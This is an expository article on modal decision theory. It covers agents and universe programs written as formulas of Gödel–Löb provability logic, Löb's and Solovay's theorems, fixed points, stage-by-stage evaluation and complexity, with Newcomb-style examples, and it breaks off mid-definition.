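# Modal decision theory: agents and universes as formulas of provability logic

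## The problem of finding an agent's computation inside a universe program

Modal decision theory is a mathematical model of choice for agents that are computations. Ordinary decision theory starts from a table that lists the outcome of each available action. An agent that is a program inside a larger program, the universe, has no such table, so it must work out from the text of both programs how the universe's result depends on what the agent returns. Modal decision theory makes this task solvable by restricting the agent and the universe to formulas of provability logic, a logic whose one special operator means "provable".

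The model grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent infer what each of its possible actions would imply about the program that describes its world. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Dai left this inference to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", and Vladimir Slepnev then supplied an explicit algorithm that searches for proofs. Versions in provability logic followed between 2013 and 2015.

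A universe program, or universe for short, is a program U() that takes no input and returns a payoff. An agent program A() also takes no input, and returns a number that stands for an action. The universe may call the agent. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills the second of two boxes only if it expects the agent to leave the first box alone. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes it as a program that amounts to this:

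```
U():
    first  = 1,000
    second = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1:  return second
    otherwise:   return first + second
```

Returning 1 means taking only the second box, and returning 2 means taking both. The first call to A represents the prediction, and the later call represents the action. Both calls run the same program, so they return the same value. An agent that returns 1 therefore gets 1,000,000, and an agent that returns 2 gets 1,000.

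U has no parameter that the agent could set. If each call to A is replaced with A's source code, U becomes a closed program whose text completely determines its payoff. Nesov calls such programs constant programs and asks how anyone could control one. His answer is that the agent has not yet inferred the payoff, and it can choose whether statements about its own output are true. By returning 1, it makes "A() = 1" true, along with everything that follows from that statement, including facts about U. The problem statement doesn't specify how the universe depends on the agent, so this dependence has to be reconstructed from the source code of the two programs.

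### Self-reference, regress and proof

A program can compute its own source code using a technique called quining. The programmer writes a template with a blank in it. The template's instructions are roughly to take the text stored in the blank, insert a quoted copy of that text into the text's own blank, call the result s, and then do whatever the agent is meant to do with s. The programmer then fills the template's blank with a quoted copy of the template itself. When the finished program runs, s is exactly the program's own text. This avoids an infinite regress of copies within copies because the program stores the template only once and builds the rest. If the program also stores the text of the universe with a gap where the agent belongs, it can put s into the gap to obtain the source code of the universe that contains it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this works for any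 computable procedure. The diagonal lemma is its counterpart for formulas, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) uses the term "quining" for both.

Although the agent A has the code of the universe U, it can't find out what happens by simply running U, because U calls A. If A begins by running U, that run calls A again, which runs U again, and neither ever returns. Barasz and colleagues note that two players who each try to simulate the other get stuck in the same regress.

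Substituting constants for the agent's output requires having already found the agent in the universe program. The method is to replace each call to A with the constant 1 and run the result, do the same with the constant 2, and return whichever number gave the higher payoff. On Slepnev's program the payoffs are 1,000,000 and 1,000, which is correct. A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* proposed this method and was answered with an example of a universe in which the relevant computation is not recognisable as a call to the agent.

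An agent that relies on proofs needs no such preparation. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) describes an agent that searches all proofs up to a maximum length for theorems of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", then returns the action a with the largest u it found. In Newcomb's problem, the two theorems it needs are easy to prove because they follow from the text of U alone, without any analysis of how A works. One of them has a false premise, since A returns only one number, and an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. The agent must be designed with some care so that implications that hold only for this reason don't mislead it. Still, this kind of reasoning breaks the regress. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which the universe can just run the agent, while the agent has to reason abstractly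 about the universe even when it has the source code.

### What a proof in Peano arithmetic is

The agent's proofs need a formal theory, and the standard choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cockburn 2013) lists five axioms: zero is a natural number; every number has a successor; zero is not the successor of any number; numbers with equal successors are equal; and any property that holds for zero, and holds for a number's successor whenever it holds for the number, holds for all numbers. PA in its usual form adds axioms for addition and multiplication, and applies the last axiom, induction, to every property that its language can express.

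A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A statement is provable if some such list ends with it. Suber notes in *Gödel's Proof* that a theory of this kind has a mechanical test for whether a list is a proof, but usually none for whether a statement is provable. A program can go through all finite lists in order and will eventually reach every proof, but if the statement has no proof, the search never ends.

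PA is about numbers, but it can express facts about programs because numbers can encode finite strings, including program texts, records of runs and proofs. If a program halts and returns 5, PA proves that it does, since checking the record of the run is a finite calculation. If a program runs forever, PA may have no proof of that.

A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves everything, because anything follows from a contradiction. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot use "PA is consistent" as a premise unless someone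 adds it as an axiom. Adding that axiom to PA gives PA+1, adding the axiom "PA+1 is consistent" to PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on.

### Copies, equivalents and predictors

If a universe program U contains the code of the agent A verbatim, we can search U for that text and treat each match as a place where the agent acts. But a match doesn't show that the agent's action affects the outcome. For example, a universe that returns A() − A() contains the agent twice and returns 0 whatever the agent does.

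The universe may also contain a different program that returns the same output as the agent. Nesov rewrites Newcomb's problem so that the prediction comes from agent2(), a program known to give the same output as agent() but otherwise unlike it. Searching the universe program's text for agent() finds the final choice but not the prediction. The amount in the second box then looks fixed, and for any fixed amount, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more, so the agent returns 2, meaning it takes both. Because agent2() also returns 2, the second box is empty, and the payoff is 1,000 when it could have been 1,000,000.

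A third version of the program takes the action as an explicit parameter, while agent2() still makes the prediction. Nesov regards the parameter as a trap because the agent may focus on this explicit dependence and neglect the implicit one through agent2(), although both matter equally to the payoff. One can also rewrite the final choice, so that the agent's code appears nowhere in the universe program.

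An agent that searches for proofs can handle all of this, provided that PA proves agent2() = agent(). It derives the same two implications as before from that equation and the text of the universe. The discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes the same point about scrambled universes in general. If the scrambled program is provably equivalent to a readable one, the agent can notice this and reason about the readable one, even though it doesn't receive U already divided into itself and everything else.

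Text matching with a finite list of known variants cannot find every program equivalent to the agent, since adding one idle step to a program gives a new text with the same output. Barasz and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with text matching in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their CliqueBot cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own, so two CliqueBots that number their formulas differently defect against each other. They concede that a list of acceptable source codes would fix this, but it would be brittle, and somebody else would have to do the reasoning needed to draw it up.

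A universe may also involve the agent without running it or any equivalent of it, by containing a predictor that reasons about the agent. Suppose the second box holds 1,000,000 if PA proves "A() = 1", where 1 means taking only that box, and is empty otherwise. If PA is sound, this predictor never fills the box for an agent that takes both. But it may leave the box empty for an agent that takes only that one. If the agent is an ordinary program that halts, PA proves whatever it returns, so the predictor errs only if it stops searching before it reaches the proof. An agent defined by what is provable, with no limit on proof length, may return 1 even though PA cannot prove that it does.

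The text of A occurs in such a universe only as part of a theorem, perhaps encoded as a single large number, so a string search may miss it. If the search does find it, substituting a value for A() gives a misleading result. With 1 substituted, the predictor looks for a proof of "1 = 1" and finds one; with 2, it looks for a proof of "2 = 1" and doesn't. The substitution therefore makes the predictor infallible, whatever the limits of the real one.

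### Why no algorithm finds dependence in general

Proof does better than text matching, but no method handles every case. Take any machine M that runs without input and build this universe around it:

```
U_M():
    run M
    once M has halted:  return 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
```

A universe depends on the agent if replacing the agent with a program that always returns 1 gives a different result from replacing it with one that always returns 2. For any program M, we can write a universe U_M that first runs M, then returns 1,000,000 if the agent returns 1 and 0 if it returns 2. If M halts, U_M depends on the agent. If M runs forever, U_M never returns anything, so it doesn't depend on the agent. An algorithm that could tell whether each universe depends on the agent could therefore tell whether each program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

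U_M contains an explicit call to A, but no algorithm can determine in general whether the run ever reaches it, so perfect recognition of the agent's code would not help. Such recognition is also impossible in general. Let B be a program that runs M and then returns whatever A returns. If A halts, B is equivalent to A exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can identify all the disguised copies of an agent.

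If M halts, PA proves that it does, and an agent that searches for proofs long enough will find the implications that connect its action to the payoff of U_M. If M runs forever, PA can prove this for some machines but not for all, because otherwise one could decide halting by searching for both proofs at once. A cap on proof length makes the agent stop, but it then misses every dependence whose shortest proof is longer than the cap. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* removes the cap by giving the agent and the universe an imaginary subroutine that always answers correctly whether a given program halts. This is enough to handle U_M for every M that does not call the oracle. But the universes in that model are themselves programs that call the oracle, and it cannot solve the halting problem for such programs.

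These cases matter more when universes aren't written with the agent in mind. An agent that doesn't know which universe it inhabits might spread its belief over all programs, typically giving shorter ones more weight. Its hypotheses would include every U_M, universes that run the agent under an unfamiliar description, universes that only predict it, and many that have nothing to do with it, all unlabeled. For each one, the agent needs to know whether and where its output makes a difference. Requiring every hypothesis to have a marked channel for the agent's actions would reintroduce Nesov's explicit parameter, and would leave out whatever the universe does with a copy or prediction of the agent elsewhere.

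### What the modal restriction gives up

Modal decision theory gains decidability by using a language that cannot express U_M. Its formulas contain truth and falsehood, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", letters for propositions, and the operator □, read as "provable in PA". The logic of these formulas is Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), and an algorithm can determine which of them are theorems. Arithmetic itself is undecidable, but the AI Alignment Forum's page on *provability logic* explains that GL is decidable because it covers only a particular subset of arithmetical sentences, in which the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" play a restricted role. Provability logic with unrestricted quantifiers is undecidable.

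GL can express far less than arithmetic can. "M halts" means that there is a number of steps after which M stops, and GL cannot express this for an arbitrary M. A modal universe has only a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes, connected by propositional logic and by what PA proves, with no loops, memory or data. Barasz and colleagues describe an agent slightly beyond what modal formulas can express. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent is unexploitable, meaning that the opponent never cooperates with a player that defects against it. Unexploitability is a claim about all players, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether such agents are tractable.

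The modal setting also removes limits on time and proof length. □φ is true when φ has a proof of any length, so a modal agent corresponds to a program with an oracle, which a computer could not run as written. *From halting oracles to modal logic* observes that an ordinary program can still, in principle, work out what such an agent does in a given modal universe.

The modal setting also leaves out source text. Barasz and colleagues prove that the players definable in this way respond only to how their opponents behave, and that CliqueBot, which compares texts, is not one of them. A verbatim copy of an agent and a provably equivalent program therefore count as the same thing, so the problem with text matching cannot arise when locating the agent. The setting can still represent a predictor that reasons about an agent, because □ expresses exactly what PA can prove about the agent.

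## Provability logic and how to compute with it

In modal decision theory, an agent's choice depends on which formulas PA can prove. GL provides a way to compute this, and therefore what the agent does.

### The language and its meaning in arithmetic

*Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) defines a formula as a propositional variable (p, q, r, ...), the constant ⊥ for falsehood, an implication A → B, or □A, where A and B are formulas. The other connectives are abbreviations, such as ¬A ("not A") for A → ⊥ and ⊤ ("true") for ¬⊥. We also write ◇A for ¬□¬A, which means that PA does not refute A, and □ⁿ for n boxes in a row, so □²⊥ is □□⊥ and □⁰⊥ is ⊥.

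A closed formula has no variables and translates into a single sentence of arithmetic. ⊥ becomes a false equation such as 0 = 1, and the connectives stay as they are. □A becomes "some number encodes a PA proof of A*", where A* is the translation of A. Since A* enters this sentence only through its code number, boxes can be nested to any depth. For example, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, and □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency.

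A formula with variables doesn't express a definite claim until we replace each variable with a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians call a choice of replacements a realization.

### Axioms and rules

GL has three kinds of axiom:

- every propositional tautology, including those that contain boxes, such as □p ∨ ¬□p;
- distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A.

Provability logic has two rules of inference. Modus ponens yields B from A and A → B. Necessitation yields □A from A, but only when A is already a theorem. It does not yield A → □A, which would mean that if A is true, PA proves A. This is false for some sentences.

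The converse, □A → A, is also missing from the axioms. This is more surprising, because every closed instance of □A → A is true if PA proves only truths. But by Löb's theorem, GL proves □A → A only when it proves A.

Another principle, □A → □□A, follows from the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *provability logic* derives it by substituting A ∧ □A for A in Löb's axiom. If A holds, then □(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A) holds, because □(A ∧ □A) implies □A. By necessitation and distribution, □A therefore implies □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). Löb's axiom then gives □(A ∧ □A), which implies □□A.

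### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether sentences that PA proves equivalent to their own provability are provable in PA. Three years later Martin Löb showed that they all are, by proving the more general result that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The proof uses three facts about PA. If PA proves A, it also proves □A, since it can check the finite proof. PA proves every instance of distribution, and it proves □A → □□A. Suppose now that PA proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence B for which PA proves line 1, and PA then proves the remaining lines too:

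```
1.  B ↔ (□B → A)        diagonal lemma
2.  □B → (□□B → □A)     from 1, by necessitation and distribution
3.  □B → □□B            instance of □A → □□A
4.  □B → □A             from 2 and 3
5.  □B → A              from 4 and the assumption □A → A
6.  B                   from 1 and 5
7.  □B                  from 6, by necessitation
8.  A                   from 5 and 7
```

PA can carry out this argument itself, and the result is Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A.

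Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥. The assumption □⊥ → ⊥ is then ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proves this statement, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

The same reasoning shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □A for every A, and therefore ¬□A → ¬□⊥. If PA could prove ¬□A for some A, it could prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. For example, PA proves that 1 is not 2, but it cannot prove that it has no proof of "1 = 2". An agent that reasons in PA can therefore never establish that an unlimited search for a proof will fail.

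### Solovay's theorem

Robert Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem, proved in 1976, states that GL proves a formula A if and only if PA proves every realization of A. The "only if" direction is soundness, which is easy to show because PA proves the translation of each GL axiom and both rules preserve provability. The "if" direction is completeness. Without it, PA could prove facts about provability that GL misses, and GL would be of little use here.

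Completeness relies on possible-worlds models. A model consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a truth value for each variable at each world. □A holds at a world when A holds at every world accessible from it. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every finite tree in which accessibility is transitive (whatever is accessible in two steps is also accessible in one) and no world is accessible from itself. Maggesi and Perini Brogi checked soundness and completeness for this kind of semantics in a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof (*Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*, 2023).

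*The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh, 1998) gives Solovay's construction. If GL does not prove A, then A fails at some world w of a finite tree. The construction adds a new world 0, from which every other world is accessible, and defines a function h that starts at 0. The function goes through all PA proofs in order. Whenever it reaches a proof that h does not finally settle at some world v, it moves to v if v is accessible from its current world. The definition of h refers to h itself, which the recursion theorem allows.

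If h settled anywhere other than 0, PA would have proved the false statement that h does not settle there. So h stays at 0. But PA cannot prove of any other world that h does not settle there, since h would then move. We realize A by replacing each variable p with the sentence "h settles at a world where p holds". PA can prove that if h settles at w, this realization of A is false. If PA also proved the realization, it would prove that h does not settle at w, which it cannot do. So PA does not prove this realization of A.

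The theorem lets us move between GL and PA. *A primer on provability logic*, a tutorial for readers of work on modal agents, recommends proving things about GL by arguing about PA, without memorising the axioms. For example, suppose GL proves □A → A. By soundness, PA proves every realization of this formula. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves every realization of A, so by completeness GL proves A.

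A closed formula has no variables to replace, so it has only one translation. The result therefore implies that GL proves a closed formula exactly when PA proves its translation. Since GL is decidable, an algorithm can determine whether PA proves the translation of any given closed formula.

When GL does not prove a formula with variables, PA may still prove particular instances of it, as the page on *provability logic* at Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations, points out. For example, GL does not prove p → □p, but PA proves the instance in which p is "1 + 1 = 2". Finding out what PA proves about a particular agent therefore requires replacing the variable for the agent's action with a closed formula equivalent to what the agent does.

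### Substituting equivalents

If GL proves A ↔ B, then it proves C(A) ↔ C(B) for every formula C, even if A occurs inside boxes. Necessitation gives □(A ↔ B), and distribution then gives □A ↔ □B. Repeating these steps for each layer of boxes, and using propositional logic for the other connectives, gives C(A) ↔ C(B).

The corresponding implication, (A ↔ B) → (C(A) ↔ C(B)), is not generally a theorem. Let A be ⊤, B be ¬□⊥, and C(p) be □p:

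```
(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥)
```

The premise is true because PA is consistent, so ¬□⊥ and ⊤ are both true. The conclusion is false because PA proves ⊤ but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, does not prove ¬□⊥. The implication is therefore false, so GL cannot prove it.

The rule requires the equivalence to be provable, whereas the implication only requires it to be true. A and B can both be true even though PA proves only one of them, and then □A and □B have different truth values. Japaridze and de Jongh list a corrected implication, in which (A ↔ B) ∧ □(A ↔ B) implies C(A) ↔ C(B). If C contains its variable only inside boxes, □(A ↔ B) is enough.

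The distinction between true and provable equality matters for agent location. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, a proof-searching agent could treat agent2() as itself because PA proved agent2() = agent(). If the equation were true but unprovable, a predictor might find a proof of "agent() = 1" but fail to find one of "agent2() = 1".

### Fixed points

An agent that searches for proofs about its own action has a circular definition, because its action depends on whether statements about that action are provable. In GL this takes the form p ↔ A(p), where the formula A(p) contains p. A solution, or fixed point, is a formula B that does not contain p and for which GL proves B ↔ A(B).

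The circular definition p ↔ ¬p has no solution, while every formula is a solution of p ↔ p. In both, p occurs outside any box. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that neither problem arises when A(p) is modalized in p, meaning that p occurs only inside boxes. A fixed point then exists, it contains no variables beyond those already in A, and an algorithm can find it. It is also unique up to provable equivalence, which means that if B and C are both fixed points of A(p), GL proves B ↔ C.

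The modal form of Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, has the fixed point ¬□⊥, so the Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Henkin's p ↔ □p has the fixed point ⊤, which agrees with Löb's answer. The fixed point of p ↔ □(p → q) is □q. To check this, we substitute □q for p, which gives □q ↔ □(□q → q). The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom, and the left-to-right direction holds because q implies □q → q.

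Agents and universes usually need several definitions at once that may mention one another, and the theorem covers this case too. Given formulas A₁, ..., Aₙ in which p₁, ..., pₙ occur only inside boxes, there are formulas B₁, ..., Bₙ such that GL proves each Bᵢ equivalent to Aᵢ(B₁, ..., Bₙ). A comment under *A primer on provability logic* proves this by solving for one variable at a time and substituting each solution into the other definitions.

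Uniqueness also holds outside the modal language. A program that refers to itself through quining corresponds to a sentence of arithmetic that may not resemble a formula of GL. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves two arithmetical sentences to be fixed points of the same modalized formula, then PA proves them equivalent. So if PA proves that the statement "the program returns 1" satisfies p ↔ A(p), and A has no other variables, that statement is equivalent to the closed formula that solves the definition, regardless of any other details of the source code.

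### Evaluating closed formulas stage by stage

A closed formula can be evaluated by hand at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. At every stage ⊥ is false, and the connectives have their usual truth tables. □φ is true at stage n if φ is true at every stage before n. Since no stage comes before stage 0, every box is true there, including □⊥. If φ is false at some stage, □φ is false at every later stage, so a box can change only once, from true to false.

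GL proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every stage. This follows from Segerberg's theorem and the ranks of worlds in its finite trees. The rank of a world is the number of steps in the longest chain of accessible worlds that starts from it, so a world with no accessible worlds has rank 0. From a world of rank n, some world of every lower rank is accessible, and no world of rank n or higher is. Because a closed formula has no variables to distinguish worlds of equal rank, it has the same value at every world of rank n, which is its value at stage n.

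Each row of this table gives the values of one formula:

| Formula | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □p, where p ↔ ¬□p | true | false | false | false |
| p, where p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true |

The formula □⊥ is true at stage 0, as every boxed formula is, and false from stage 1 on because ⊥ is false at stage 0. The formula □□⊥ is true at stages 0 and 1 and false from stage 2 on, because □⊥ is true at stage 0 but false at stage 1. In general, □ⁿ⊥ is true at stages 0 to n − 1 and false from stage n on.

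For the circular definition p ↔ ¬□p, the rows have to be filled in from left to right. At stage 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every later stage, □p is false because p was false at stage 0, so p is true. The row for p matches the row for ¬□⊥, which confirms the fixed point given earlier.

This calculation also shows why circular definitions are harmless when p occurs only inside boxes. The value of p at each stage then depends only on earlier stages, so it has exactly one possible value. In p ↔ ¬p, p occurs outside any box, so its value at each stage would have to be the opposite of itself.

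A closed formula with boxes nested d deep has the same value at every stage from d on. The proof is by induction on d. If d = 0, the formula has no boxes and its value never changes. For the next step, suppose φ has depth d − 1 and is constant from stage d − 1 on. If φ is true at all stages up to d − 1, it is true at every stage, and so is □φ. If φ is false at one of those stages, □φ is false at every stage from d on. In both cases □φ is constant from stage d on, and combining such formulas with connectives cannot introduce later changes.

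A closed formula's final value is its truth value as a claim about the natural numbers. The final value of □φ is true exactly when φ is true at every stage. This is the condition for GL to prove φ and, by Solovay's theorem, for PA to prove φ, which is what □φ means. The connectives work the same way on final values as on ordinary truth values, so the result extends to all closed formulas.

The Gödel sentence p is true, because its final value is true, but PA doesn't prove it, because it is false at stage 0. The table also shows where the substitution example fails. At stage 1, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but only ⊤ is true at stage 0, so □⊤ is true at stage 1 and □¬□⊥ is false.

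Two definitions that depend on each other can take longer to settle. Let p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p:

| Variable | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | false | false |
| q | false | false | true | true |

At stage 0 both boxes are true, which makes p true and q false. At stage 1, □q is false because q was false at stage 0, but □p is still true, so both variables are false. At stage 2, □p is also false, and q becomes true. The fixed points are therefore □⊥ for p and ¬□□⊥ for q.

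Neither definition has boxes nested more than one deep, but q does not settle until stage 2. In circular definitions, the number of different boxed formulas, here □p and □q, limits how many stages the values can take to settle. Each boxed formula can change value only once, and if none changes from one stage to the next, nothing changes afterwards. With k different boxed formulas, all values are therefore constant from stage k on.

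Every row that eventually becomes constant belongs to some closed formula. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at stage n, so joining such formulas with "or" can produce any finite set of stages, and negating the results gives the rows that end in true. Every closed formula is therefore equivalent to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. In the modal setting, the statement that an agent takes a particular action is equivalent to some combination of these claims about consistency.

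### Provability in PA+n

In GL's notation, the axiom that PA+n adds to PA is ¬□ⁿ⊥. A proof of φ from this axiom is the same as a PA proof that the axiom implies φ. Provability in PA+n can therefore be written with the ordinary box:

```
PA+n proves φ:    □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ)
```

With n = 0 this reduces to □φ, since ¬⊥ is always true. With n = 1 it is □(¬□⊥ → φ), which is how Barasz and colleagues write provability in PA+1.

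The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false at stages 0 to n − 1 and true from stage n on. The implication ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ is automatically true wherever its premise is false, so PA+n proves a closed formula φ exactly when φ is true at every stage from n on. For example, ¬□⊥ is false only at stage 0, so PA+1 proves it and PA does not. ¬□□⊥ is false at stages 0 and 1, so proving it requires PA+2.

Stage n corresponds to a hypothetical situation in which the axiom of PA+n is true but PA+n is inconsistent. At stage 0, PA itself is inconsistent, so every box is true. At stage 1, PA is consistent but proves □⊥, so PA+1 is inconsistent. None of these situations is real if PA is sound, but PA cannot rule out any of them, and each added axiom rules out one more.

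PA+1 can also prove that some searches fail, which PA can never do. The formula ¬□φ is true at every stage from 1 onward exactly when φ is false at stage 0. PA+1 therefore proves that PA has no proof of "1 = 2". It does not prove that PA has no proof of □⊥, since □⊥ is true at stage 0.

If a closed formula has boxes nested d deep, it reaches its final value by stage d, so PA+d proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false. This does not hold for arithmetical sentences in general. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct players whose moves against each other are undecidable in every PA+n.

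### How hard the computation is

Deciding whether GL proves a formula with variables is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem with an amount of memory bounded by a polynomial in the length of the formula, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within such a bound. Many computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems require more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Švejdar (2003) proved in *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom* that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single variable.

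Closed formulas are much easier to decide. *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (Pakhomov 2013) and *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) both report that GL's closed formulas are decidable in polynomial time. One algorithm computes the truth value of each subformula at each stage. A formula of length ℓ has at most ℓ subformulas, and its boxes are nested fewer than ℓ deep, so a table with ℓ rows and ℓ columns contains every value needed. Each entry takes one step, because □φ is true at stage n + 1 exactly when both □φ and φ are true at stage n.

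This shortcut fails when a formula contains a variable, because the variable can be true at one world and false at another of the same rank. A single sequence of stages then can't represent the whole tree, and the algorithm may have to explore many branches.

Some modal logics are hard even without variables. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* notes that K, which is GL without Löb's axiom, is PSPACE-complete even for closed formulas. Pakhomov proved that the same is true of GLP, an extension of GL with infinitely many provability operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *provability logic* cites him for a polynomial-time result about GLP, but the polynomial-time result in his paper is about GL. According to *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025), GL's closed fragment contains infinitely many pairwise inequivalent formulas,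 so its simplicity is not due to having only a few distinct formulas.

*A primer on provability logic* says that PSPACE-completeness "sounds pretty bad", but that the formulas of interest may be short enough for it not to matter. The problem does not arise for a fully specified agent and universe, because their definitions leave no free variables. Filling in the stages from left to right then gives every value in polynomial time, without first writing out the fixed points. Software for modal agents uses this kind of evaluation.

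## Agents, universes and decision problems as formulas

The simplest agent in provability logic is a single formula A. Slepnev (2014), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, defines it like this:

```
A ↔ □(A → o)
```

The formula A is true if the agent acts and false if it doesn't, and o stands for the outcome the agent aims for. The agent is defined by A ↔ □(A → o), where □ means "PA proves", so it acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies the outcome. The outcome may itself depend on A, but the definition still has exactly one solution because A occurs on the right only inside the box.

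In a set of slides, Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, illustrates such an agent with the question "Would you like some chocolate?" A is true if the agent says yes, and o is true if it gets chocolate. Four possible hosts give four versions of o:

- The host gives chocolate to everyone (o = ⊤). PA proves A → ⊤ because it is a tautology, so A is true at every stage, and the solution is ⊤.
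- The host gives chocolate to nobody (o = ⊥). A → ⊥ is the same as ¬A. At stage 0 every box is true, so A is true and ¬A is false. From stage 1 on, □¬A is therefore false, and so is A. The solution is □⊥.
- The host gives chocolate to those who say yes (o = A). A → A is a tautology, so the solution is again ⊤.
- The host gives chocolate to those who say no (o = ¬A). A → ¬A is true exactly when A is false, so the definition again reduces to A ↔ □¬A, and the solution is □⊥.

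| Outcome o | Solution for A | A at stage 0 | A from stage 1 on | o at stage 0 | o from stage 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | ⊤ | true | true | true | true |
| ⊥ | □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| A | ⊤ | true | true | true | true |
| ¬A | □⊥ | true | false | false | true |

The values from stage 1 on are the actual ones. The agent gets chocolate from every host except the one who never gives any. With the last host, it gets chocolate by saying no, although it never looks for a proof that "no" leads to chocolate. It says no because PA has no proof that "yes" does. Since A is true at stage 0, PA cannot prove that the agent says no, but PA+1 can.

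The definition needs the box. With the host who gives nothing, the agent says no, so the implication A → ⊥ is true, but PA doesn't prove it. An agent that acted on true implications instead of provable ones would have to satisfy A ↔ (A → ⊥), which is equivalent to A ↔ ¬A and has no solution.

### Logical causality

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* proposes the phrase "logical causality" for the relation between A and o. Ordinary causality doesn't apply to mathematical facts, since it makes no sense to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. Once the definitions are solved, A and o are both closed formulas, with no variables to set. The outcome can still follow the agent's choice because A refers to o by its code number, and whether A is true depends on what PA proves about them.

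A commenter on the post objected that the name "logical causality" suggests an account of what would follow from any false mathematical statement, such as π = 3, whereas the model covers only statements about an agent's actions. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that an agent embedded in its environment needs counterpossible reasoning, which is reasoning from logically impossible premises, to make decisions. They discuss one approach based on proof search and another based on graphical models.

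The name is also too strong because a provable implication from action to outcome is not enough to show that the outcome depends on the action. The first and third hosts lead to the same solution, with A and o both equal to ⊤, and in both cases PA proves A → o. But the first host would have given chocolate even to an agent that said no.

### Lists of formulas

A single formula can represent only two actions or two outcomes. To allow for more, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* uses several formulas for the action and several for the outcome, and treats each combination of truth values as a separate action or outcome. Benja Fallenstein, one of the authors of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead gives each action and each outcome a formula of its own. A list φ₁, ..., φₙ is provably exclusive and exhaustive if GL proves that exactly one formula in it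 is true. For two formulas, this means that GL proves

```
(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂)
```

For closed formulas, the condition is that at each stage, exactly one of them is true. The list □⊥, ¬□⊥ meets this condition, but the list ⊤, □⊥ does not, because both of its formulas are true at stage 0. PA therefore cannot prove that at most one of them holds, even though only ⊤ is actually true.

A modal universe is a provably exclusive and exhaustive list of closed formulas O₁, ..., Oₖ, where Oᵢ means that the i-th outcome occurs. Since the agent cares only about how good an outcome is, we can join equally good outcomes with "or" and sort the resulting formulas from best to worst. If the first and third of three outcomes are equally good and better than the second, the sorted list is U₁ = O₁ ∨ O₃ and U₂ = O₂.

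An agent is a list of the same kind, A₁, ..., Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes its i-th action. Fallenstein calls this a modal agent, but Barasz and colleagues use that term for a game player whose formula has places for its opponent's moves.

Two further definitions leave one side open:

- A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent. It is a provably exclusive and exhaustive list P₁(a), ..., Pₙ(a), where a stands for the variables a₁, ..., aₘ. These variables may occur anywhere in the formulas.
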